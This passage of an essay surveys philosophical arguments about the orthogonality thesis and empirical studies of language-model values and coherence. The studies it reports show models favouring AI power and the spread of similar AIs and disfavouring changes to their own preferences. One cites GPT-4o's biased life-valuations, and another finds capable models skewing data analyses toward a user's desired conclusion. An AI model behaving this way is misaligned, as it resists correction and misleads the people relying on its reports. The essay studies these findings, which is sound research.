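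Even if this saves the thesis only by defining intelligence narrowly, as a critic could complain, the agent would still be dangerous, because skill at prediction and planning makes it powerful whatever people call that skill. The definition cannot settle whether a mind could become very good at prediction and planning without also developing moral sensitivity, which depends partly on how minds learn.

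### Moral learning and general learning

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) considers a possible "root connection" between the ability to respond properly to evidence and the ability to respond properly to ethically relevant features of a situation, such as harm and intention. If developers added ethics to a finished intelligence as a separate part, someone could remove it without making the machine less intelligent. But if the two abilities develop together, removing the ethical one might seriously damage the machine's general ability to solve problems.

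Much of Railton's evidence comes from children. Babies depend on the people around them, so they have to learn to predict what those people will do. This leads them to form a picture of other people's goals and beliefs, and to see situations from other viewpoints. They also have to trust people before they have evidence that those people are trustworthy, because a baby who waited for evidence would learn very little.

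Signs of moral behaviour appear early. In their second year, children will try to help a stranger who has failed at a task, without being encouraged or promised a reward. By the age of three or four, children in a range of cultures question rules that seem unduly harmful or unfair, even when the rules come from someone in authority. Railton reports that two-year-old humans and chimpanzees are said to be about equally good at solving problems alone. But the human children can spontaneously work together on a task and share the rewards, which even adult chimpanzees cannot do. Railton thinks such cooperation made language and culture possible, and with them much of what people call human intelligence.

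Railton also cites research on adults. Psychopaths tend to have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves. Brain imaging suggests that moral judgement relies heavily on a network that also supports memory, imagining the future and working out what other people are thinking. He takes these findings as support for the view that moral thinking is continuous with other kinds of thinking.

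This is good evidence that, in humans, moral understanding is closely connected with understanding other people, but weaker evidence that understanding people leads to caring about them. Knowing what will hurt someone is as useful to a torturer as to a nurse. A single impairment might also make psychopaths both indifferent to others and bad at planning, in which case the indifference would not be the cause of the bad planning.

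Railton acknowledges that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be quite intelligent and succeed for a long time by taking advantage of others. He replies that exploiting a community that produces knowledge is easier than building one, and that no known human community consists mainly of people who play trust games selfishly. This may be true of humans, who begin with little knowledge and need one another to get more. But an AI could learn from what human communities have already written down. It could also make copies of itself that shared a goal and so cooperated fully with one another, without caring about anyone else.

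Railton calls his evidence from psychopathy suggestive and says he has no expertise in how artificial systems might learn ethics. He proposes that AI systems could start with curiosity and a readiness to trust and cooperate, then learn alongside people. But if developers have to supply the readiness to cooperate, it does not come from intelligence. Dung notes that Railton's view is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since it would make an immoral superintelligence unlikely but not impossible.

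### Learning what a paperclip is for

Petersen (2016) suggests in *Superintelligence as superethical* that an AI could become ethical while working out what its own goal means. Nobody could write down every detail of a complex goal in advance. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, or objects too small to hold anything people would call paper. If an object must have some chance of being useful to count as a paperclip, a machine that destroyed all the paper and all the people could no longer make any, so the paperclip maximizer would be considerably less threatening.

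The machine would therefore have to learn the details of its final goal, which seems impossible. If it changes the goal for a reason, that reason seems to depend on some deeper goal, which must have been its final goal all along. If it changes the goal for no reason, it has not learned anything. Petersen answers that the machine can aim for coherence, adjusting its beliefs, plans and ideas about its goal until they fit together. People do something similar when they want to be happy and gradually work out what that involves.

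An agent can be coherent without being kind. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be thoroughly coherent. Petersen therefore adds an argument about what makes someone the same agent over time.

Petersen uses the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the Tuesday example. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday arrives she will be horrified and cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the appointment. She seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

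For software that can copy or divide itself, there may be no clear difference between a future self and a descendant. A shared purpose connects them. Petersen argues that this connection also extends back to the machine's designers, so the machine should interpret its goal in light of what they wanted, which was presumably useful paperclips. The designers' goals are connected in turn to other people's. He thinks a machine that tried to make all these goals fit together would be doing something very close to ethical reasoning.

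The step back to the designers is plausible if they built the machine to treat its instructions as evidence of what they wanted. But then its respect for their wishes comes from its design. A machine designed differently could understand why people want paperclips without adopting their reasons. The step to everyone else is even weaker. Even if the boundary between a machine and its copy is unclear, the machine can still clearly have different goals from a stranger who is trying to switch it off.

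Petersen points out that his argument may not apply to a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making as many objects as possible of a certain alloy, shape and size. He gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, and says that people should still "tread very carefully". Häggström likewise reasons that the chance that the three-part argument is correct makes a catastrophe less likely but does not remove the risk.

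### A machine that knows and does not care

Dung replies that the arguments from moral ability misunderstand the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer might write better ethics papers than anyone and still have no motive to follow its own conclusions, like the imagined cube-maker with full marks in ethics.

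This answers the comparison with mathematics well, but it answers Railton less completely, because he is interested in whether learning could lead a machine to give weight to other people's interests as well as understand them. It also seems to conflict with moral internalism, the view that moral judgements always motivate, because on that view a machine could not judge that killing is wrong and be indifferent to it.

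Dung accepts strong internalism for the sake of argument and considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but feel no motivation to act on it. Such a person could be a professor of moral philosophy, and some psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists usually accept that amoralists exist but deny that they make sincere moral judgements. When an amoralist says that killing is wrong, they may mean only that other people call it wrong, or they may not fully grasp the concept of wrongness.

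Internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it does not imply that learning moral theory will make anyone behave well. Similarly, counting only people who eat no meat as vegetarians does not make anyone give up meat. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that it was not making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung remarks "is not comforting".

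A defender of the three-part argument could reply that such a machine does not really know the moral truth, and that a superintelligence would. This reply depends on whether moral knowledge includes the motive to act. If it does, the premise that intelligence leads to moral knowledge already assumes that intelligence leads to good motives. If it does not, internalism does not guarantee that the machine will care about what it knows. To avoid both problems, the defender would have to show that an indifferent machine would be worse at something else, such as prediction or planning. Railton's root connection might provide a reason to think so, but his evidence for it comes almost entirely from humans.

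If Dung is right, very little of the exception remains. Internalism rules out a machine that sincerely judges killing to be wrong and has no motive to avoid it, but it allows one that behaves identically without making the judgement. Weak orthogonality is therefore unaffected.

Moral knowledge would still matter to an agent that already wanted to do what is right, whatever that turned out to be. Greater intelligence might help it discover that making paperclips was a mistake, but its final goal would stay the same, so this would not be an exception to the thesis.

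The orthogonality thesis could also have an exception if indifferent superintelligences were possible but rare. The training that makes AI capable might tend to produce concern for people along with an understanding of them. This tendency would depend on what the AI learned from and whom it had to cooperate with, and different training might produce the same intelligence without the concern.

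## Values that change when an agent's concepts change

In the arguments from moral knowledge, a machine might examine its goal and reject it. Jessica Taylor, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a goal can also change without the machine rejecting it. An agent states its goal in concepts that it revises as it learns.

Taylor calls her view the obliqueness thesis, extending Bostrom's geometrical metaphor. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones, and that minds don't divide neatly into a part that believes and a part that values. She rejects the orthogonal picture, in which an agent's beliefs improve as it becomes more intelligent but its values stay the same. She also rejects the "diagonal" view she attributes to Land, in which the final goals of all agents converge on one point. She argues mainly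 against strong orthogonality, though she thinks some of her arguments cast doubt on the weak version too.

### Goals stated in old physics

An agent's ontology is the set of things and categories it uses to represent the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms. Its programmers then give it quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined and may not appear at all. The agent now has a better theory of the world but no way to tell whether it is achieving its goal.

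De Blanc's remedy is to translate backwards. Suppose $U$ scores the states of the old ontology. The agent looks for a map $\phi$ that takes each state $s$ of the new ontology to a state of the old one, and then applies the old score:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = U(\phi(s))$$

If a new state corresponds only loosely to several old ones, the map assigns each old state a probability, and the agent averages their scores, weighted by those probabilities.

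Many maps are possible, so de Blanc looks for the ones that come closest to making the two models interchangeable. If an agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts an action's effect there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should work in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar observations. A computer search adjusts the maps to minimize the total mismatch.

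He tried this on an example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells, and it wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of the search matched the ends with the ends, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle cell had no counterpart, so the map split it almost evenly between the old second and third cells. The translated goal was to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

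The same map gives an odder result if the agent's goal was to stand in the old second cell. The translated goal would give a score of 1 to the new second cell and about 0.5 to the middle one. The agent would then partly want to be in a place it previously had no concept of, and its old goal doesn't determine whether that is right.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to a certain class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. Taylor's more basic objection is that any translation distorts something when the new ontology does more than add detail to the old one, as new theories in physics have done. Adopting such a theory is like discovering that a house has extra rooms and that the doors lead to different places. An agent could choose the translation that distorts least, but it would need a way to measure distortion, and Taylor thinks the choice of measure is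 a matter of preference that rationality doesn't settle. De Blanc's search used one measure, and another might have produced a different goal.

Taylor expects the concept of a paperclip to be most natural for minds of roughly human intelligence and less natural for far more intelligent minds. If she is right, goals and intelligence are correlated through the ontologies that agents use, which counts against strong orthogonality. She also suggests that weak orthogonality could fail for values that are incompatible with a realistic picture of the world. Tegmark's physics challenge raises the same possibility.

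### Concepts that survive translation

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* describes a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its goal is defined in terms of everyday objects with shapes and colours. A prankster replaces its model of the world with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal isn't defined for particles.

One reader of Dai's essay suggests a repair. Before the prank, the robot had one process that turned the world into a map of everyday objects and another that scored the map. Together they score the world directly, whatever it is made of, so the robot could keep both and use particle physics only to predict their output. This works well in familiar situations, and it suggests that weak orthogonality survives for a great many goals. It works less well when the robot becomes able to make things its mapping process never had to classify.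 That process might count some of them as coins by accident, and the robot would have to decide whether its goal includes them.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a concept is certain to carry over from one agent's model of the world to another's. In its setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything that connects the two parts, so that anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. If Alice could also work out the value of her variable from either part alone, she can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers.

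If each part alone reveals Alice's variable, the two parts share that information. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain Alice's. The converse also holds, because if one of the parts alone did not reveal Alice's variable, Bob could use a complete description of that part as his own variable, and Alice's would not be a function of it.

Temperature is their standard example. Two separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, and measuring either chunk gives a very good estimate of it. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no further information about the other. The theorem allows for small errors of this kind, so the goal de Blanc used to introduce the problem may be among the easiest to carry into a new physics.

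Taylor wrote that a satisfactory solution would change her mind, and this is a partial one. Wentworth and Lorell point out that suitable variables don't always exist. Their theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the two parts, but an agent often replaces its ontology because the old one predicted badly. It isn't obvious that "paperclip" meets the theorem's conditions, and "a good life" seems less likely to. Still, Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples and that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people can recognize, which suggests that different minds in the same world arrive at similar concepts fairly often. Even *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a paperclip maximizer could translate its goal.

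### Limited minds becoming more consistent

An ideal agent, like AIXI, updates its probabilities correctly on new evidence and picks the action with the highest expected utility, but no real agent can do all the calculations this requires. Taylor argues that agents of low intelligence will therefore be far from the ideal, and that agents will tend to approach it as they become more intelligent.

One reason for an intelligent agent to get rid of inconsistent preferences is the money pump. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps, it has the fruit it started with and three pennies fewer. Taylor concludes that strong orthogonality is false, because high intelligence fits poorly with very inconsistent values, and low intelligence with perfectly consistent ones. She also doubts weak orthogonality, since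 badly inconsistent values would limit an agent's intelligence.

This restricts the form of an agent's goals much more than their content. The fruit trader can become consistent by reversing any one of its three preferences, and its favourite will be apples, bananas or cherries depending on which it reverses. The argument implies that conflicting goals are unstable, but it doesn't apply to simple goals such as maximizing the number of paperclips, which contain no conflict to resolve.

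Taylor's preferred model of a limited reasoner is logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that the reasoner hasn't proved or disproved. Many programs bet on the statements, a theorem prover settles the bets it can, and the market prices serve as the probabilities. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, and different reasoners may end up with different probabilities for them. In that respect these probabilities resemble final goals. But they also shift as the reasoner thinks, because they have to fit its other beliefs, and it usually can't tell in advance which statements can't be settled. If an agent's idea of a good outcome were a symbol in such a system, more thinking would keep changing what the agent took to be good.

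A designer could try to avoid this by keeping the goal outside the system, which would then estimate only matters of fact, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce. Taylor replies that designs with a simple division between beliefs and values tend to break down. A program that searches through enormous numbers of other programs may find one that has its own aims and takes over, which she calls an optimization daemon. A comment under her earlier post *Maximally Efficient Agents Will Probably Have an Anti Daemon Immune System* also supposes that daemons have daemons of their own. If competition among them was strong enough, and defences at every level added overhead that grew with complexity, orthogonality would probably be false, but those are large assumptions. Taylor's own cases are mostly thought experiments about idealized designs, so they show that a clean division is harder to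 build than it looks, not that it is impossible.

### Exchanging beliefs for values

Taylor also argues that beliefs and values are partly interchangeable. Let $P(w)$ be the probability an agent gives to world $w$, and $U(a,w)$ the value it puts on the result of action $a$ in that world. It chooses the action with the highest total of $P(w) \times U(a,w)$ across all worlds. Now pick any statement $e$ that is true in some worlds, and write $[e(w)]$ for 1 if it is true in $w$ and 0 if it is not. A second agent gives more probability to the worlds where $e$ is true and cares less about what happens in them:

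$$P'(w) = \frac{P(w)\,(1+[e(w)])}{Z}, \qquad U'(a,w) = \frac{U(a,w)}{1+[e(w)]}$$

Here $Z$ is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When the second agent multiplies probability by value, the factor $1+[e(w)]$ cancels:

$$\sum_w P'(w)\,U'(a,w) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w)$$

Every action's expected value is divided by the same number, so the two agents always make the same choice. With two equally likely worlds and $e$ true only in the first, $Z$ is 1.5:

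| | World 1 ($e$ true) | World 2 ($e$ false) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's probabilities | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Value of act A | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Value of act B | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Second agent's probabilities | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| Value of act A | 2 | 0 | 4/3 |
| Value of act B | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Both agents choose A and think it is a third better than B. Someone who saw only their choices couldn't tell which agent was which.

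The exchange works only if the outcomes that the agents value include whether $e$ is true. Suppose an agent cares only about the number of paperclips. One machine makes a paperclip only in World 1, and another makes one only in World 2. If the agent thinks the worlds are equally likely, it doesn't mind which machine it gets. If its probability for World 1 rises to two thirds, it prefers the first machine. To restore the tie, the agent would have to value a paperclip in World 1 half as much as an identical one in World 2, which conflicts with caring only about the number of paperclips.

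Abram Demski's *Probability Is Real and Value Is Complex* describes a more general exchange, based on the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. A traveller must go left or right. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth +1 and the right path to bandits worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village worth +0.5 and the left path to a swamp worth −0.5. The worlds are equally likely, and the traveller has no idea yet which path they will take. Demski plots each combination of world and path as a point on a graph, with its probability on one axis and its probability times its value on the other, then rotates the points by 30 degrees. After the rotation, Left World is about 25 per cent likely if the traveller goes left and about 69 per cent likely if they go right. The traveller now seems to believe that their choice of path is evidence about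 which world they are in, but they still go left.

One reader doubts that this is more than a cool mathematical trick. Whether it can happen depends on which decision theory one uses. A comment under *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* explains that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory doesn't fix a unique set of probabilities without further conditions, such as unbounded utilities or direct judgements about which of two events is more likely. Demski notes that his rotation is impossible under the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, though he considers the way they exclude it a cheat.

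Taylor concludes that an agent's values probably depend on its intelligence, because its beliefs plainly do and beliefs and values can be interchanged. She applies this to Yudkowsky's example of aliens who pay for paperclips. Yudkowsky helps the reader imagine wanting paperclips by supposing an odd belief about what the aliens will do, but she argues that an intelligent agent would keep revising such a belief.

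But the duality doesn't show that an agent's values change when it learns. Suppose both agents in the table see a clue that is three times as likely in World 2 as in World 1. The first agent's probabilities become 1/4 and 3/4, so A is now worth 1 and B is worth 2.25. The second agent's probabilities become 0.4 and 0.6, so A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 1.8. Both agents switch to B without changing their utility functions. The duality is a good reason to doubt that we can infer an agent's values from its choices alone, which matters to anyone trying to inspect an AI. But it is a weak argument against orthogonality, and Taylor ranks it below the argument from consistency.

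### Symmetries that thinking reveals

People who think hard about their values often find that they have been treating similar things differently. Someone may believe that being the same person depends on keeping the same atoms, and then hear the argument that this treats identical arrangements of matter as different. Someone else may think it worse to torture one person than to put a speck of dust in the eye of each of a vast number of people, and then struggle to write down a scoring rule that agrees without having horrible consequences in other cases. Taylor doesn't defend the conclusions of these arguments, but she observes that people who have thought more about such questions accept them more often, and she expects a superintelligence to notice even more symmetries.

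The observation is weaker evidence than it looks, since people who enjoy tidy principles may be the ones who spend years on these puzzles. Reflection also doesn't always settle the answer. Another of Taylor's examples is the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Many people accept the premises that lead to this conclusion but reject the conclusion itself. To resolve the conflict, one person may drop a premise while another may accept the conclusion. A paperclip maximizer that already counts every paperclip equally may have nothing comparable to revise.

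A defender of orthogonality could say that these people are only learning what they valued all along, but Taylor finds it hard to see how the change could be ordinary learning on top of fixed values. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) offer a way to treat learning and value change together. They extend Jeffrey and Bolker's theory so that an agent can refine its values as well as its beliefs, and they prove a theorem about the value of refinement that resembles the familiar one about the value of information. They also find that when both parties to a zero-sum contest refine their values, it characteristically becomes a contest in which both can gain. If this is right, an agent could have reason to welcome some value changes that goal integrity would lead us to expect it to resist. This applies to agents whose values leave room for refinement, and an agent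 with a very precise goal may have little.

### Human values would change too

Taylor can't say how strongly intelligence and values depend on each other. Her rough guess is that they are three degrees apart, almost diagonal, but she admits it is unclear what question this answers. One critic replies that a theory of obliqueness is meaningless without the angles. The critic points out that under general relativity the three dimensions of space aren't exactly at right angles, yet artillery calculations can safely treat them as if they were, and thinks discussions of alignment can treat intelligence and values the same way. The complaint is fair where prediction is concerned, but the critic is also guessing by assuming that the dependence is negligible.

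Taylor's arguments apply to human values too, so they give no support to someone worried about AI who hopes that values depend heavily on concepts because a machine might then lose a dangerous goal. Human drives concern things like food and social acceptance, and evolution shaped them long before anyone knew physics. The brain doesn't seem to have a separate part that stores values and stays the same while the rest learns. People work out much of what they value through language and reflection, as when a philosopher's argument persuades someone to live differently.

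Dai gives a similar account of pain and the self. In everyday thinking, pain is like a label attached to a person, but physics has no such labels. People manage by keeping their everyday ontology and consulting physics only when they need it. Dai doubts that this would work if minds ran on many kinds of hardware and existed in huge numbers of copies. Someone who wants everyone's views to count equally would then have to decide whether a thousand copies of one mind get a thousand votes, and their present values may not determine the answer.

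Taylor concludes that building a superintelligence with humans' current values is probably impossible. She thinks people should aim for modest increases in intelligence and try to limit how far their values drift at each step. Dai replies that the failure to find a good translation method so far is very weak evidence that none exists, and hopes for a general procedure that could translate values from any ontology to any other. Dai also thinks alignment matters as much as ever if superintelligences could end up with different values and humans could recognize only some of these as their own.

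Dai seems right about this. If a paperclip maximizer's concept of a paperclip breaks down, the machine will probably pursue some neighbouring concept instead, and there is no reason to expect that concept to be human welfare. A machine that cares about people has many more concepts to carry over, such as "person", "pain" and "consent", and mistranslating any one of them could make it dangerous.

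## How values vary with capability in language models

Researchers can use language models to test some of these arguments on real systems. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text from a huge quantity of human writing (pre-training). Developers then usually train it further to be a useful assistant (post-training). Models vary widely in ability, so researchers can check whether more capable ones also have different values. The answer is evidence about the likelihood claim, but it does not test weak orthogonality.

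### Fitting a utility function to a chatbot

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 chat models choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 500 that ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. For each pair, the model had to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which outcome it would prefer. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes. A model with no preference may always answer "A", and averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split.

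To get from choices to a utility function, they assumed that the utility of an outcome $x$ varies from one answer to the next around an average $\mu(x)$, with variance $\sigma^2(x)$. What matters for a choice between $x$ and $y$ is the gap between their averages, compared with how much the answers vary:

$$z = \frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}$$

The cumulative normal distribution then converts $z$ into the probability that the model chooses $x$, which is one half when $z$ is 0 and approaches 1 as $z$ increases. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1, a horse has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. Then $z$ is 1, and the model should choose the kayak about 84 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match the model's choices. If the model chooses a kayak over a horse, a horse over a parrot and a parrot over a kayak, no averages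 will match well, so the quality of the fit measures coherence.

The fit improved steadily as models became larger and scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a circle like the one above fell below 1 per cent. More capable models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results, even when they had to estimate the odds themselves, as with a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. In such cases, the size of the error correlated with MMLU scores at about −0.68 across models.

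Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many options, but the fitted utilities still leave much of the models' behaviour unexplained.

Mazeika and colleagues report the finding closest to an exception to orthogonality, which they call "utility convergence". They wrote each model's utilities as a list of numbers and compared the lists in pairs. Models with high MMLU scores had more similar lists than models with low scores, even when the models came from different developers.

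### What the models preferred

Most models had similar political preferences across 150 proposals for American policy, in line with earlier reports that models lean left. Larger models were more strongly opposed to an AI gaining power by coercion. Models moderately favoured other kinds of power for AI, and this did not change with model size. Many also moderately favoured outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves multiplied.

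Another result resembles goal integrity. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the models to rank these futures among other outcomes. Larger models tended to give lower ranks to reversals of stronger preferences. The researchers find this concerning, but they add that it doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

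The most troubling figures come from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They imply that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

Nobody asked GPT-4o for these ratios directly. The researchers fitted a curve to its utilities for different numbers of lives:

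$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here $N$ is the number of lives in group $X$, and $a_X$ and $b_X$ are constants. They then calculated how many lives in one group would have the same utility as a given number in another. Because the curve is logarithmic, a modest gap in utility becomes a large ratio of lives. If $a$ were 0.5 for two countries, a gap of 1.15 between their curves would give a ratio of ten to one. The bias may well be real, but the ratio makes it sound more deliberate than it is. Mazeika has since said that letting models reason before they answer brings the ratios much closer to one to one.

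Even if the convergence were entirely genuine, these results would be weak evidence that intelligence leads to moral truth, because models can agree on views that hardly any moral philosopher would defend.

### A harder test of coherence

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that a model has coherent values just because a utility function fits its choices well. They argue that a utility function can be fitted to almost any fixed set of choices, so the test is whether it also fits new cases. They took outcomes from the earlier study and had a language model write weaker and stronger versions of each to form a seven-rung ladder. One ladder might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. The rungs had to differ in quality or intensity, not in quantity. After checks by people and by another model, 100 ladders remained.

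Every rung was compared with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. If a model chooses a mediocre generator over a holiday half the time, it should choose a good generator over the same holiday at least half the time. A ladder passes against a given outcome only if the model chooses each rung over that outcome at least as often as it chooses the rung below. The table gives the percentage of passes for some of the 16 configurations, which covered ten models.

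| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0 | – |

The average was 59.5 per cent. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did best of the GPT-5.4 models. The Llama model, which is small and much older, slightly outscored the full GPT-5.4 even when GPT-5.4 could reason. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not come from scale, though reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model. They also suspect that developers make small models more coherent by training them on the output of larger ones, which would make any effect of size harder to see.

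When models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97 per cent of the time, so ignorance of the ladders can't explain the failures.

One small dip in the rejection rate is enough to fail the test. Seven different rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries, so a 60 per cent pass rate is far above chance. But a model that rejects every rung equally often also passes, because its rate never falls. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which, with reasoning on, had the highest pass rate but the smallest share of comparisons with a detectable upward trend (58 per cent). The test therefore gives good reason to doubt that current models have fully coherent values, but weaker reason to rank the models.

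Coherence doesn't measure whether models' values converge, because two perfectly coherent models could prefer opposite outcomes. Shared mistakes could also make incoherent models alike.

Later work supports both sides. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) examines choices between realistic tasks instead of questions about kayaks and asteroids, and again finds that more capable models have stronger and more coherent preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits utilities to the choices of seven recent models on religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting, and 88.9 per cent in the worst case.

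But *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that all six models tested failed a joint check on whether their numerical answers to different kinds of question fitted a single utility function. The inconsistencies were sometimes large enough to reverse which offer a model preferred. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) also reports that a model's ranking of countries shifts with its deployment setting, although Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they placed the questions after pages of software code.

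These findings are compatible because a capable model answers one kind of question in one setting as if it had a stable ranking, but the ranking often fails to carry over to a different kind of question or setting. An agent with a final goal in Bostrom's sense would need a ranking that carries over much better.

### Accurate models that bend to the user

More capable models may also be more willing to adopt an aim that a user supplies. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models an invented dataset of treatment prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. They had built the data, so they knew the right answer was that prices rose by about 8, 10 and 7 per cent in three departments and not at all in the other three.

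In one prompt, the user asked neutrally what effect mergers had on prices. In another, the user began by saying they wanted to show that hospitals did not raise prices, and in a third, that hospitals did. All three prompts used the same data and the same factual question. With up to 30 runs per prompt, and a second version of the data relabelled as shops, this produced 2,160 responses.

"Intelligence" meant accuracy under the neutral prompt, and "integrity" meant resistance to the prompt that asked for no effect. Allen and Peterson measured resistance by the proportion by which a model's estimate fell under that prompt. For example, if a model estimated a rise of 2 per cent under the neutral prompt and 0.5 per cent under pressure, its estimate fell by three quarters. The most accurate models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, were often the ones whose estimates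 fell the most. Newer models tended to be more accurate and less resistant to pressure.

Fourteen models is a small sample, and a model could reasonably read "I want to show" as a request to argue one side. A weak model might also seem steady because it doesn't notice the hint. Allen and Peterson similarly suggest that the skill needed to see several ways of analysing data also lets a model find the one its user would like.

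The models used the same analytical skill to support whichever conclusion the user wanted, which is roughly what one would expect from the orthogonality thesis. However, the experiment doesn't reveal the models' final goals. A model would behave this way if its final goal were to please its user, or if it had no goals and had learned to complete requests.

### Models on the human map

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The researchers put 150,000 queries to each model and placed the models' answers on the same ten scales as the respondents' answers. The scales come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values and include power, security, tradition and benevolence.

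Most models were further in their values from the closest country than any two countries were from each other. The models' answers also varied little, and 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the people of any country surveyed. Zhang and colleagues sorted the human respondents into five types. Most leading models came closest to the rarest type, about one in ten people, who score high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

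They also claim that more capable models form a tighter and more settled cluster, but their figures only partly support this. The leading closed models had an average internal spread of 0.159, compared with 0.110 for the open models, most of which were small. Claude Opus 4.6 had the widest spread of all, at 0.480. The closed models' distances from the average human also covered a wider range.

The closed models do share a nearest human type more often, since nine of the 12 listed match the rare one. But six of those nine come from OpenAI, including GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than GPT-5 and slightly further from the average human. OpenAI's approach to training would explain this pattern at least as well as intelligence.

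Post-training clearly affects the values a model expresses. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned versions gave more concentrated answers and had moved on the map, in a direction that depended on the developer. Qwen models moved almost straight towards the human average, while early Llama models moved well off to one side.

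### Learning facts and values from the same text

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models because they learn what is true and what is worth doing from the same human writing.

The argument begins with the frame problem, the difficulty of knowing which of many possibilities deserve attention. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take $10{,}000^{500}$, or $10^{2000}$, different forms, too many for any computer to score against a goal and pick the best. People manage because their values direct their attention to what matters, while language models do so by continuing a text in a way that is plausible given the text they were trained on. Authors mostly write things that their readers will find acceptable, so a plausible continuation will usually be both relevant and decent.

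Heylighen applies this to the paperclip maximizer. In his example, someone asks a very clever language model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible. The model might invent new materials, including ways to turn living tissue into metal-like wire, but it would never propose feeding people into the factory. Nothing in its training text would make that a plausible next step, except perhaps commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment. Each step of the plan has to be plausible in its own right, so the final goal alone never determines the means.

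This is a convincing explanation of why chatbots usually give civil answers. It also explains why a model that nobody has told to value human life behaves as if it had some regard for it, which a simple picture of replaceable goals does not.

Training on human writing is much less convincing as a general exception to the orthogonality thesis. Human writing also includes propaganda, confessions, war plans and the thoughts of fictional murderers, and a good predictor must be able to continue all of them. The likely ending of "Killing innocent people is" differs between a newspaper editorial and a villain's monologue. The model therefore learns many sets of values and when each applies.

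Mazeika and colleagues had a language model answer their questions in the role of various American politicians. The utilities it gave for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. A model can evidently express very different values without a change in capability.

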